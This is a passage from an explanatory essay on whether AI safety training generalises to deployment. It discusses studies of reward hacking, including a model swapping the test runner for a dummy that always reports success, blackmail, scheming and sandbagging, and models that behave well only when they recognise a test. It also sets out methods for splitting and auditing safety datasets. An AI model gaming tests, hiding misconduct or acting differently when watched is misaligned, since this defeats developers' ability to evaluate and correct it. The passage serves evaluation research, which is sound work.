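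In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave ordinary chat-style safety training to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests, but its misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an early case of a wider pattern, in which a model behaves well until something in the prompt resembles its bad training data.

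In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. On the standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. With the same change, GPT-4.1's rate rose from below 2.1% to 31.2%. In another version, they trained the models on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless chats. These models could pass the standard test but still misbehave when the prompt contained a coding cue.

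The cue can also be a topic. GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which the 20% that contained fish were poisonous. It then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a person who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to a person who was bored on a road trip. An evaluator who did not know about the recipes would have no reason to ask about fishing.

Tools add another difference, because a model's actions can contradict its text. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found cases in which a model wrote refusal language while making a prohibited tool call. A scorer that read only the text would have counted these as safe. Similarly, the office assistant could promise to disclose the mistake while deleting the log entry that records it.

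A developer may be able to measure some of this distance before training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the model's internal activation on a test prompt, $a(x)$, with the average activation on the training prompts, $\bar a$, using the cosine of the angle between them. One can write the distance as

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(a(x), \bar a\big).$$

In all twelve settings the study examined, prompts that were farther away before training elicited less misaligned behaviour afterwards. This at least partly answers the question Sculley and colleagues left open about how to measure whether a test is new. The study measured bad behaviour, and good behaviour may not spread in the same way.

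### Beneficial traits

OpenAI tested its beneficial-trait training on 53 independent evaluations and found gains on 44. Some evaluations resembled the training conversations more than others, and the closest differed from them in little but the source of the prompts. Sixteen of the 53 used prompts derived from real user traffic, with personal details protected. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the trained model did better on 14 of these, with an average gain of 3.6 percentage points. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 points, so the other 37 must have averaged about 11.5. The gain was smaller on the material most like deployment, although those tests may have had less room for improvement.

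One further run left out all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, some of which use rubrics written by physicians. Another run used only health conversations as its safety data. That model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. These tasks differ from the health conversations in subject, format and kind of misbehaviour, so practice on similar cases is a poor explanation for the improvement.

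The team also tested whether the conversations alone had produced the improvement by training another model on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while training with the original rewards produced significant gains on seven of them. As with Anthropic's advice data, the improvement depended largely on which responses the training favoured.

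Across the alignment evaluations, the trained model refused 23.9% of the time and the comparison model 13.2%, so Jagadeesh and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where neither model refused. They found an average gain of 0.110 over 20 evaluations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain averaged 0.199 on the seven evaluations that came from their own generator and 0.061 on the other 13. The difference was close to zero on tests of scheming and of deception in the model's reasoning, but most of the other gains remained. Leaving out refusals may hide some real improvement, because refusing is sometimes the right response.

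Jagadeesh and colleagues note that a test of cheating in code and a conversation about a dubious medical claim may both depend on a shared tendency towards honesty, even though they look very different. If so, the test is less distant from the training than it appears. They regard this as part of their hypothesis. It would be good news for a developer, provided that the situations in deployment depend on the same tendency.

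### Documents about well-behaved AI

Training can also use documents instead of conversations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. One model read 230,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a choice and behaves well. A second read the same number of documents in which the AI behaves badly, and a third read none. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and related reasoning, with no safety training.

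The three models finished in the expected order on the tests most similar to the training documents, which were multiple-choice questions that included the ones the documents came from. The differences were smaller on questions taken from an AI safety textbook. The model trained on documents about good AIs and the model trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same on five of seven chat evaluations. The former did better on the blackmail evaluation, and the latter did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three models' average scores on agentic tasks did not differ significantly.

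Both models that had read documents scored at least as well as the model that had read none on every chat evaluation, and much better on blackmail. Without the model that read about badly behaved AIs as a control, OpenAI might have attributed these results to the examples of good behavior. It tentatively suggests that any documents on the topic make alignment more salient to a model.

Anthropic had more success with documents than OpenAI did. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on over 300 million tokens of text about Claude's constitution, including some stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from over 60% to 25%. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, so the amount of text does not explain the difference, but the content or the later training, which also differed, could.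 Anthropic compared its model with one not trained on the documents, so part of its gain could also come from their topic.

Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concludes that training on synthetic documents does not protect such a model from the wider misalignment that can follow.

### Cheating in new environments

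Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. In a 2026 study, researchers taught it to two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, using only reinforcement learning. They gave the models many coding environments with different loopholes, without telling them in advance that the loopholes existed. GPT-OSS-120b found some inventive exploits. When it could not alter the tests, it replaced the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success.

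The cheating spread unevenly to environments with a different structure. In one new task, GPT-OSS-120b could cheat by obtaining more processors than it was allowed. It cheated more as training went on, and also found a trick the researchers had not expected, doing long calculations before the timer started. In other environments the models tried one exploit and gave up, or never looked for the file that would have shown them how to cheat.

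The researchers tested the models' character by asking them about themselves, reading many conversations and running six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. The results hardly changed after training, and misalignment stayed near zero except on one test, which Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned a collection of tricks and only a slight inclination to use them. Almost all the environments involved software, and longer or better training might have had broader effects. The same two models become broadly misaligned when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour, so the result depends on the training method as well as the model.

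A safety environment could produce the reverse of this result. Its developers might hold out whole environments, see the good behaviour carry over, and conclude that the model's character had improved, when the model might have learned only good habits for software tasks. Those habits would be worth having, but they would be a poor basis for predicting what the model does as a medical adviser.

Human judgement of which settings are similar is also unreliable. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices. Larger models exploited these users less in an environment where the model was a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but more in one where it was a general assistant advising on similar temptations (+0.81).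 Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details such as the assistant's role and how openly the prompt described the user's weakness. Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful.

### The distances crossed

In these studies, tests can differ from training in four ways. The wording can change while the situation stays the same. The scenario can change, such as from blackmail to fraud. The format can change, such as from documents to conversations. The model's autonomy can also change, from answering a user to acting with tools or the reverse. Every test below changed the wording, so the table leaves it out.

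| Training material | Test | Scenario | Format | Autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Anthropic's honeypots | Same structure | Same | Same | Misalignment fell from 22% to about 1% |
| Synthetic honeypots | Anthropic's audit | New | Varied | Varied | No substantial improvement |
| Advice to users | Anthropic's honeypots | New | New | New | Fell from 22% to about 1% |
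| Safety chats, after learning to cheat | Agentic tasks | New | New | New | Misalignment persisted |
| Conversations on beneficial traits | Prompts from user traffic | New | Similar | Mostly the same | Better on 14 of 16 |
| Health conversations | Coding tasks that invite cheating | New | New | New | Score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 |
| Documents about AI | Multiple-choice questions | Same or similar | New | Same | Clear effect of good and bad examples |
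| Documents about AI | Chat evaluations | New | New | Same | No consistent effect of good and bad examples |
| Documents about AI | Agentic tasks | New | New | New | No significant difference |
| Coding tasks that reward cheating | Other tasks with loopholes | New | Partly new | Same | Cheating spread unevenly |
| Coding tasks that reward cheating | Questions about character | New | New | New | Almost no change |

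Training on advice to users and training on ordinary safety chats both used conversations and were tested on autonomous action, but only the advice training clearly carried over. The degree of difference between training and test therefore does not determine whether training will carry over. The studies also started with different models and faults, and most changed several things at once, so they cannot show which kind of difference is the greatest obstacle.

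Kutasov and colleagues came closer to isolating one in a smaller experiment. They took chat environments in which users make harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. The model then improved slightly but significantly faster on the honeypots, even though it had still not practised acting on its own.

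## Models that recognise a test

Most of these tests were visibly staged, like the training material, no matter how much they otherwise differed from it. A model that can tell a staged situation from ordinary use may learn to behave well only when it suspects a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. It can mislead developers even if every test template is new.

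Suppose the office developers hire a second team to write a new test about different mistakes in different kinds of office. The new scenarios share no template or seed scenario with the old ones, but they will probably still have an invented company, a handful of files and a conveniently timed temptation, because that is the quickest way to write a honeypot. An assistant that had learned to admit its mistakes whenever a situation looks staged would pass the new test as easily as the old one, and might still hide its mistakes in real work.

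The size of the error depends on how often the model takes a situation for a test. Let $a_T$ be that share among test episodes and $a_D$ the share among situations in deployment. If the model misbehaves at rate $m_1$ when it suspects a test and at rate $m_0$ when it does not, then

$$\text{actual rate} - \text{reported rate} = (a_T - a_D)(m_0 - m_1).$$

Suppose the assistant suspects a test in 90% of test episodes and 1% of real situations. It hides 2% of its mistakes when it suspects a test and 25% when it does not. The developers would report that it hides 4.3% of its mistakes, but the actual rate would be about 24.8%. The formula has the same form as the one for template overlap, except that developers cannot calculate $a_T$ by counting items in their own files. It assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test it fails to recognise as in a real situation.

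Unlike leakage and template overlap, test recognition can arise even when the training and test data are alike only in appearance. Keeping the test secret or using a group-disjoint split does not help.

Data leakage and test recognition can occur together. BrowseComp is a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, and some of its answers have leaked online through papers and blog posts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers, so in those runs recognition led to the leak.

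Template overlap within a test also makes recognition more damaging. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic says it withheld the full results of one honeypot suite for Claude Haiku 4.5. The suite had many similar variants of three core scenarios, and the model often said in all three that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore expected that the model had also recognised the test in the remaining runs without saying so.

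Even without training on a test, developers can select a model that recognises it. If they run the same tests on many snapshots of a model and release one that passes, a snapshot that behaves well only in tests is as likely to be released as one that behaves well everywhere.

### The anti-scheming study

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, encountered this problem in a joint study of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Training against scheming may stop it or teach the model to hide it better, and the two results look the same from outside. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), therefore proposes that such training should generalise far beyond its own scenarios, hold up when the model recognises a test, and work on a model that already has misaligned goals.

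Deliberative alignment teaches a model to cite and apply a written specification. The specification here had rules against deceptive or covert actions and guidance for when those rules conflict with other goals. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on a narrow set of environments with incentives to break rules in secret.

They then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training. These covered other kinds of misbehaviour, including sabotage, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), in settings that ranged from software engineering to corporate offices and game theory problems. No prompt told the models to act covertly, but covert action would have helped them reach a goal.

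The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Template overlap is a poor explanation for the drop, because the scenarios and the kinds of misbehaviour had both changed.

Evaluation awareness, measured as the share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation, rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. In one evaluation, o3 learned that it would not be released if its sandbagging was discovered, and then had to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging. It sometimes graded honestly only because it had worked out that the situation was a test of its alignment.

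Apollo Research also reports counterfactual tests on o3, which showed that reasoning about being evaluated makes covert actions less frequent. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that removing this awareness increased covert behaviour and injecting it had the opposite effect.

Stated awareness of being evaluated cannot explain the whole improvement in either model. Even if every sample in which the trained o3 mentioned an evaluation would otherwise have contained a covert action, stated awareness would account for only 4.5 of the 12.6 points by which the rate of covert actions fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points. The true shares are probably much smaller. These limits assume that the published averages cover the same samples, and they do not apply to awareness that the models left unstated.

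The study produced mixed results on the third requirement. The researchers first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, but further probing found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. The model did not resist the training, though a more capable schemer might. In a separate experiment, capability training after the anti-scheming training raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%.

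### Inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic honeypots, mentioned being tested much more often than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* includes results from two outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute found unprompted remarks about being evaluated in 16.6% of Sonnet 4.5's outputs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research counted unambiguous references in 58% of its runs with Sonnet 4.5, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk by a co-author of the anti-scheming study, puts the rate for models like Sonnet 4.5 at 54% to 80%. The rates vary so much because they depend heavily on the scenarios.

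Anthropic also looked inside the model for awareness of being tested. Researchers compared a snapshot from early in post-training with the final model to see how its features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable concept, had changed. On the honeypots, features for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text were among those that had grown most.

The researchers then inhibited 14 patterns that might support evaluation awareness, by steering the model's activations in the opposite direction while it worked. Ten of the patterns were features, and the researchers obtained the other four from pairs of prompts. For instance, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

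| Test | Stated awareness | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions with a pattern inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Inhibiting ten random features caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so disturbing the model did not by itself cause the increase. Without any inhibition, Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypot prompts and more than 40% of the research-sabotage prompts. Anthropic concludes that awareness accounts for only part of the newer model's improvement.

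The honeypot result only weakly supports the second half of that conclusion. With 100 prompts, the worst-case rate of 9% is statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4's 11%, so awareness could have produced nearly all of the improvement on this test. However, 9% is the highest of 14 results, and the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. The honeypots came from a distribution very similar to the training scenarios, so practice on near-copies could also explain the good behaviour. The research sabotage result is better evidence of a real change, because a few percent is far below 40%.

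Inhibition had a stronger effect on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, in some cases raising its rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model in ways that did not depend on awareness of being tested.

Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suggests that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more salient. When researchers inhibited the model's awareness of being tested, it mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not pursue goals of its own. This is reassuring about the model's motives, but it does not make the test score a better predictor of behaviour in deployment.

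### Did test-like training cause it?

Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argue that training on test-like environments caused the problem in Sonnet 4.5. Their argument has four premises, and the system card contains evidence on each.

1. Sonnet 4.5 is much more likely than Sonnet 4 to say that it is in a test. The figures from the outside testers support this.
2. That recognition makes the model appear better behaved. The inhibition experiments support this for some tests, though not for financial crimes.
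3. Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios that resemble its alignment tests. The system card says so about the synthetic honeypots.
4. Such training strengthens the habit of spotting tests. If the rewarded response is always to refuse the bait, noticing that something is bait is a dependable way to earn the reward.

The fourth premise is the causal one, and it has the least direct support. Anthropic found remarks about tests in training transcripts, mostly from environments about high-stakes agentic behaviour. In one transcript, the model described the situation as a test of whether it would falsify financial documents. Anthropic expected a connection with its expanded safety training but wrote that it did not have a complete picture. The habit appeared where the theory predicts it, but this does not show that those environments produced it.

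The strongest evidence against the causal claim comes from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). Metagaming is reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised, beyond the scenario in the prompt. It includes evaluation awareness, but a model can also metagame without considering whether it is in a test, for instance by avoiding a forbidden tool because a monitor might notice.

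The study followed o3 through part of its capability training, before any safety training. Stated awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on alignment environments. It stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply started labelling every test an alignment test. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise in metagaming either, because in a scenario where the model could falsify logs, metagaming increased while reasoning length hardly changed.

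Claude Opus 4.5 is a second problem for the theory. Anthropic did not train it on the synthetic honeypots, yet it reached a similar level of awareness after a different training procedure, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The speaker expects any model trained with modern reinforcement learning to develop this awareness by default.

Training on test-like scenarios is therefore not necessary for evaluation awareness, but it could still have contributed to it in Sonnet 4.5. When UK AISI asked that model directly whether a situation was a test or real use, it was about as accurate as earlier models, so its ability to recognise tests had not obviously grown. But the model brought the subject up more often, and safety training could well affect that tendency.

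The OpenAI results are also compatible with a weaker version of the argument. During o3's capability training, the model thought more about graders (metagaming), but misaligned actions stayed frequent or increased in many of the alignment scenarios. Later safety training on staged scenarios might then teach a model which behaviour such graders reward. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the safety data looks like a test, then compare their awareness of being tested and their behaviour in realistic settings.

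If Pan and Greenblatt are right, the office developers should be able to reduce the problem by replacing the honeypots with advice conversations. But if capability training produces most of the awareness, the assistant may recognise tests before the developers write their first template.

### Results from 2026

Evaluation awareness has continued to grow. In June 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Neo Research had found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near the level of American ones within a few months. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted something similar about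 its own newer models in December.

The effect of inhibiting a model's awareness that it is being tested varies with the model and the kind of misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that this inhibition made the model more cooperative with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. In Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, the same kind of inhibition increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

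In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal states review each transcript. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape what it did. A score of 6 means that the evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot use the 43% to correct the audit's other results.

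*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), reports a small experiment with a honeypot task that a model could complete by cheating. With the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." added to the start of the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference, with rates of 57% and 53%.

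Fable 5.2 also cheated in almost none of the environments in a honeypot benchmark that peralice was helping to build, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws. The honeypot benchmark alone would have overstated the model's honesty. The work took a few days, and the author calls it very tentative. The comparison rests on a single ordinary task, which also differed from the honeypots in other ways.

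### What developers can measure

Stated awareness is the easiest thing to measure. A second model reads the outputs, and the written reasoning if it is available, and counts remarks about tests. The count depends on which remarks qualify. Sonnet 4.5, for example, often remarked that a user seemed to be testing it, as someone might in an ordinary conversation, without identifying a formal safety evaluation. Models can also use words that a keyword search for "test" or "evaluation" would miss. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice that o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was supervising or grading it.

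Real traffic gives some idea of $a_D$, the share of deployment situations that a model takes for tests. In samples of recent traffic, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding agent Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. These two figures come from different models and count only the metagaming that reviewers could see. Both are still far below the 10% to 100% rates at which Sonnet 4.5 stated that it was aware of being tested in Anthropic's honeypots. For tests like these honeypots, $a_T - a_D$ is likely to be almost as large as $a_T$.

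Developers can also rate a test's realism by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use, or by showing it two transcripts and asking which looks more like a test. UK AISI regards evaluation awareness as a key issue for alignment evaluations and has worked on making its scenarios more realistic. In one such project, Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from an improved version of the Petri audit to be less test-like than those from the original in 74% of cases.

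Anthropic used a realism filter in its audit of Sonnet 4.5. Another model checked each message before the auditing model sent it, and could reject anything that might reveal the test. The filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. The small increase is mildly reassuring, although the filter removed only the more obvious signs of a test.

A realistic setting may not be enough to hide a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 conference paper on open-weight models, found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. The office developers could add hundreds of authentic-looking emails and still give the test away by asking the assistant to do something no manager would ask. In the same study, removing system prompt instructions that encouraged the models to reflect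 on their own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models.

Realism ratings and counts of remarks measure only recognition. To measure its effect, developers can write each scenario in a test-like version and a deployment-like version and run both before and after training. In the deployment-like version, the office assistant's mistake might come up halfway through a long day of real tasks, among files from an actual company that has given its permission. These are invented results:

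| Version | Mistakes hidden before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-like | 30% | 4% | 26 points |
| Deployment-like | 32% | 22% | 10 points |

The gain on the first version is 16 points larger than the gain on the second. The two versions should differ only in how staged they look. Adding a sentence about a benchmark, as in the Fable experiment, takes less work and changes less of the prompt. However, it shows how a model responds to being told about a test, which may differ from how it responds when it infers that it is being tested.

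Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test makes the remaining runs trustworthy only if models always state their awareness. In one of Anthropic's honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 could delete files that proved its own misconduct. It refused without mentioning a test, but deleted the files when researchers inhibited a pattern associated with testing. One transcript is weak evidence, but it suggests that unstated awareness of the test influenced the refusal.

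A model's silence about the grader after safety training is just as hard to interpret. In OpenAI's log-falsification scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% in a late snapshot of o3's capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. In another scenario, where the coding task was impossible and the model could only pretend to solve it, metagaming fell slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

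Training a model not to mention tests would make its awareness of them harder to detect, because it could stop remarking on tests while still recognising them. OpenAI is instead using its models' written reasoning, while it remains readable, to check other methods of detecting metagaming.

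## How to construct the splits of a safety environment

A better split prevents template overlap and makes many leaks easier to find, though it does not stop a model from recognising a test. Developers should choose the split before any training, because they can no longer test a model on a scenario it has trained on, and people who have already seen some scores may favour the split that gives the model better scores.

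### Recording where episodes come from

For each episode, the office developers should record the seed scenario, the template, the language model and prompt that produced the text, the person who wrote or edited it, and the scorer. The program that generates the episodes can save this automatically, which is much easier than reconstructing it later. Two episodes about overwritten figures, for example, may come from one seed scenario or from two people who had the same idea.

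*FormStruct-Bench* (Ban, Zhu and colleagues, 2027) tests how well AI systems read the layout of forms, such as tax and medical forms. People annotated 70 blank forms as templates, and a program filled in each one 100 times. Each of the 7,000 filled forms has a record of its template and the settings that produced it. For test cases, the record also includes the result of a human review.

### Linking episodes and assigning groups

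The next step is to link related episodes. Let $o_f(i)$ be the entry in field $f$ of episode $i$'s record, and let $F$ be the fields that count as a shared origin. Let $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ be a similarity score between two episodes, and $\tau$ a threshold. Two episodes are linked if

$$o_f(i) = o_f(j) \ \text{ for some } f \in F, \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{sim}(i,j) \ge \tau.$$

A group is a connected set, meaning every episode reachable from a given episode by following links. Two members of a group may look quite different if a chain of similar episodes connects them. The developers then assign each whole group to training, validation or test. Lavertu and colleagues' program for biochemical data starts from the same idea but uses only similarity links.

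Suppose the office developers link episodes that share a template. They get 40 groups of 50 episodes, and holding out 8 groups gives them a test set of 400 episodes. As calculated earlier, in nearly every such split, each test template shares a seed scenario with at least one training template. If the developers instead link episodes that share a seed scenario, they get 10 groups of 200. Holding out 2 of these also gives 8 templates and 400 episodes, but no test episode shares a seed scenario with training. A similarity search might then show that two seed scenarios, an invoice sent to the wrong client and a contract sent to the wrong client, are really the same idea. Linking them leaves 9 groups.

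The developers should record every field but link episodes on only some of them. If one language model wrote all 2,000 episodes, linking on the generating model would put every episode in one group and make a split impossible. Linking on a shared scorer would cause the same problem. To find out whether the result depends on the generator or scorer, the developers need a separate test with a different one.

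A low similarity threshold can also link all the episodes into one set, since most office episodes contain similar greetings, signatures and file lists. For this case, Lavertu and colleagues use an algorithm that divides a large connected set into densely linked clusters. They then delete any training item still linked to a test item. The office developers could also compare one-sentence summaries of what went wrong, which would leave out the boilerplate.

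To choose the threshold, Lavertu and colleagues recommend collecting a sample of real cases and measuring each one's distance from its nearest training example. The right threshold gives the test cases about the same distances from the training set as the real cases. If most mistakes at a pilot customer closely resembled a training scenario, the office developers could use a fairly lenient split. Without deployment data, they have to guess, and it would be sensible to try several thresholds.

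Lavertu and colleagues' results also help address the earlier objection that a grouped split may lower scores only by removing useful training examples. On their peptide data, the correlation between a neural network's predictions and the measured values was 0.664 under a random split and 0.505 under the grouped split. They had cut the random split's training set to the same size, so the number of examples does not explain the difference. In one random split, the correlation was 0.729 for test peptides with a very close relative in training and 0.498 for those without a close one. The second figure is close to the grouped split's, which suggests that having close relatives in training caused most of the difference, although peptides without them may also be harder to predict.

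Seed scenarios are easiest to split before anyone turns them into templates. Whoever writes the test templates then never needs to see the training templates, and the two sets can use separate lists of names and companies. With ten seed scenarios, the developers might use six for training, two for choosing between versions of the assistant and two for the final test.

The 500 episodes without a mistake should follow the same assignment. The developers could write a version of every template in which the assistant did the work correctly, and keep it in the same group as the original. The template would then no longer indicate whether there is anything to disclose.

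With only two test scenarios, the result could depend heavily on which two the developers picked. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), a study of agents that take actions they have judged unsafe, sorted scenarios into 12 families and used two splits, one holding out three families and the other six. The office developers could train five versions of the assistant, each with a different pair of seed scenarios held out, so that every scenario is used once as a test. This takes five training runs, and it measures how well the training method works, not how well any one version behaves.

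### Levels of testing

Held-out episodes can differ slightly or greatly from training episodes. Each test in the table below also includes the changes from the rows above it where possible.

| What is new | Office example | What a gain supports |
|---|---|---|
| Filling | A training template with another firm and other sums | The assistant did more than memorise exact texts |
| Wording | The same status report, rephrased throughout | The behaviour does not depend on particular phrases |
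| Template | The overwritten figures come up in a reply to the colleague who lost them | It carries over to other situations involving the same mistake |
| Seed scenario | The assistant misses a deadline, and no training scenario involved deadlines | It carries over to other mistakes that this team would think of |
| Generator | Another model writes new scenarios from another prompt | It does not depend on one model's habits of writing |
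| Task format | A coding agent has to report that it broke a program | It carries over to other kinds of work |
| Whole test | An outside group's honesty evaluation, with its own scorer | It does not depend on this team's idea of honesty |

If the gain falls sharply between two rows, the difference between those rows suggests what the improvement depends on. The developers also need to run every test on the untrained model. The tests in every row still look staged, and fixing that requires the realistic versions discussed earlier.

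A single split can produce more than one of these tests. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained agents to follow safety rules by imitating demonstrations from a set of 30 tasks. It held out six randomly chosen tasks, with all their demonstrations, to test the agents on new tasks. For each of the other 24, it used seven demonstrations for training and put two in a separate evaluation set to test the agents on familiar tasks.

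A test split can also change several things at once. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts from a training dataset how a model will misbehave. Its test cases pair new datasets with new models that are more capable than any used to build the system. A good result on such a test is strong evidence, but a bad one does not show which change caused the failure, so a developer who wants to find the cause should also run tests that change one thing at a time.

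Babayev, Sinitsa and colleagues (2026) suggest two further kinds of test in *SerenAI*, a company paper on predicting the steps of a workflow. One combines familiar rules in an unfamiliar sequence. The other changes a single detail so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. For example, the assistant in the office environment might have overwritten the figures and then restored them from a backup before anyone used them. An assistant that still reported the figures as lost would have overfitted to the template.

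The generator has its own row because text often carries traces of its source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined classifiers that detect malicious prompts. A simple classifier using a language model's internal features identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. If one dataset contains mostly malicious prompts, a detector trained on several datasets can learn to recognise that dataset instead of malice. The study therefore left one whole dataset out of training at a time and tested the detector on it.

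Developers should state the level at which they split the data, because readers can't infer it from the term "held-out" alone. For example, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which describes a way to repair the safety of fine-tuned models, splits the prompts of each benchmark about 60:40 and explains that results on the smaller part measure generalization within the same suite, not transfer to other prompts.

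### Checking for leaks

A group-disjoint split does not remove a cue that appears in every group, such as the timestamps in the SETI competition. The developers can look for such cues with a quick check like the one in the internet traffic study. They train a simple classifier using only information that should not matter, such as file size, creation time or template number, and then test on groups it has not seen whether it can identify the episodes that contain a mistake.

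Public safety benchmarks often fail this check. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) applied it to five image sets that test whether models recognise unsafe situations. A simple classifier given only coarse colour statistics reached an AUC of 1.000 on one set, 0.989 on another and 0.895 on a third, so colour alone largely separated the safe cases from the unsafe ones in these three sets.

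On the other two sets, the AUC was only about 0.59. But a classifier with richer information about the image could separate the cases without reading the user's request, so passing the check with a weak classifier does not prove that a dataset is clean. To prevent this, the study used the same image in a safe and an unsafe case, so that no classifier could tell the cases apart from the image alone.

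Developers should repeat the check after they correct the data. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) used a classifier based on seven properties of an image file, such as its width and size. The researchers then selected a corrected set in a way that partly guaranteed this classifier would fail. Refitting the classifier on the corrected set still revealed a weak signal. They also point out that merging two sources can create a new cue if the source of a case determines its label.

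The same problem occurs in records of what agents do. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) audited data for testing guards, which are models that approve or block an agent's actions. In a sample from LinuxArena, where agents work on live software systems, the attacks had shorter commands than the honest work, and average command length alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.910. The office developers should compare the length, number of files, time of day and tone of their episodes with and without a mistake.

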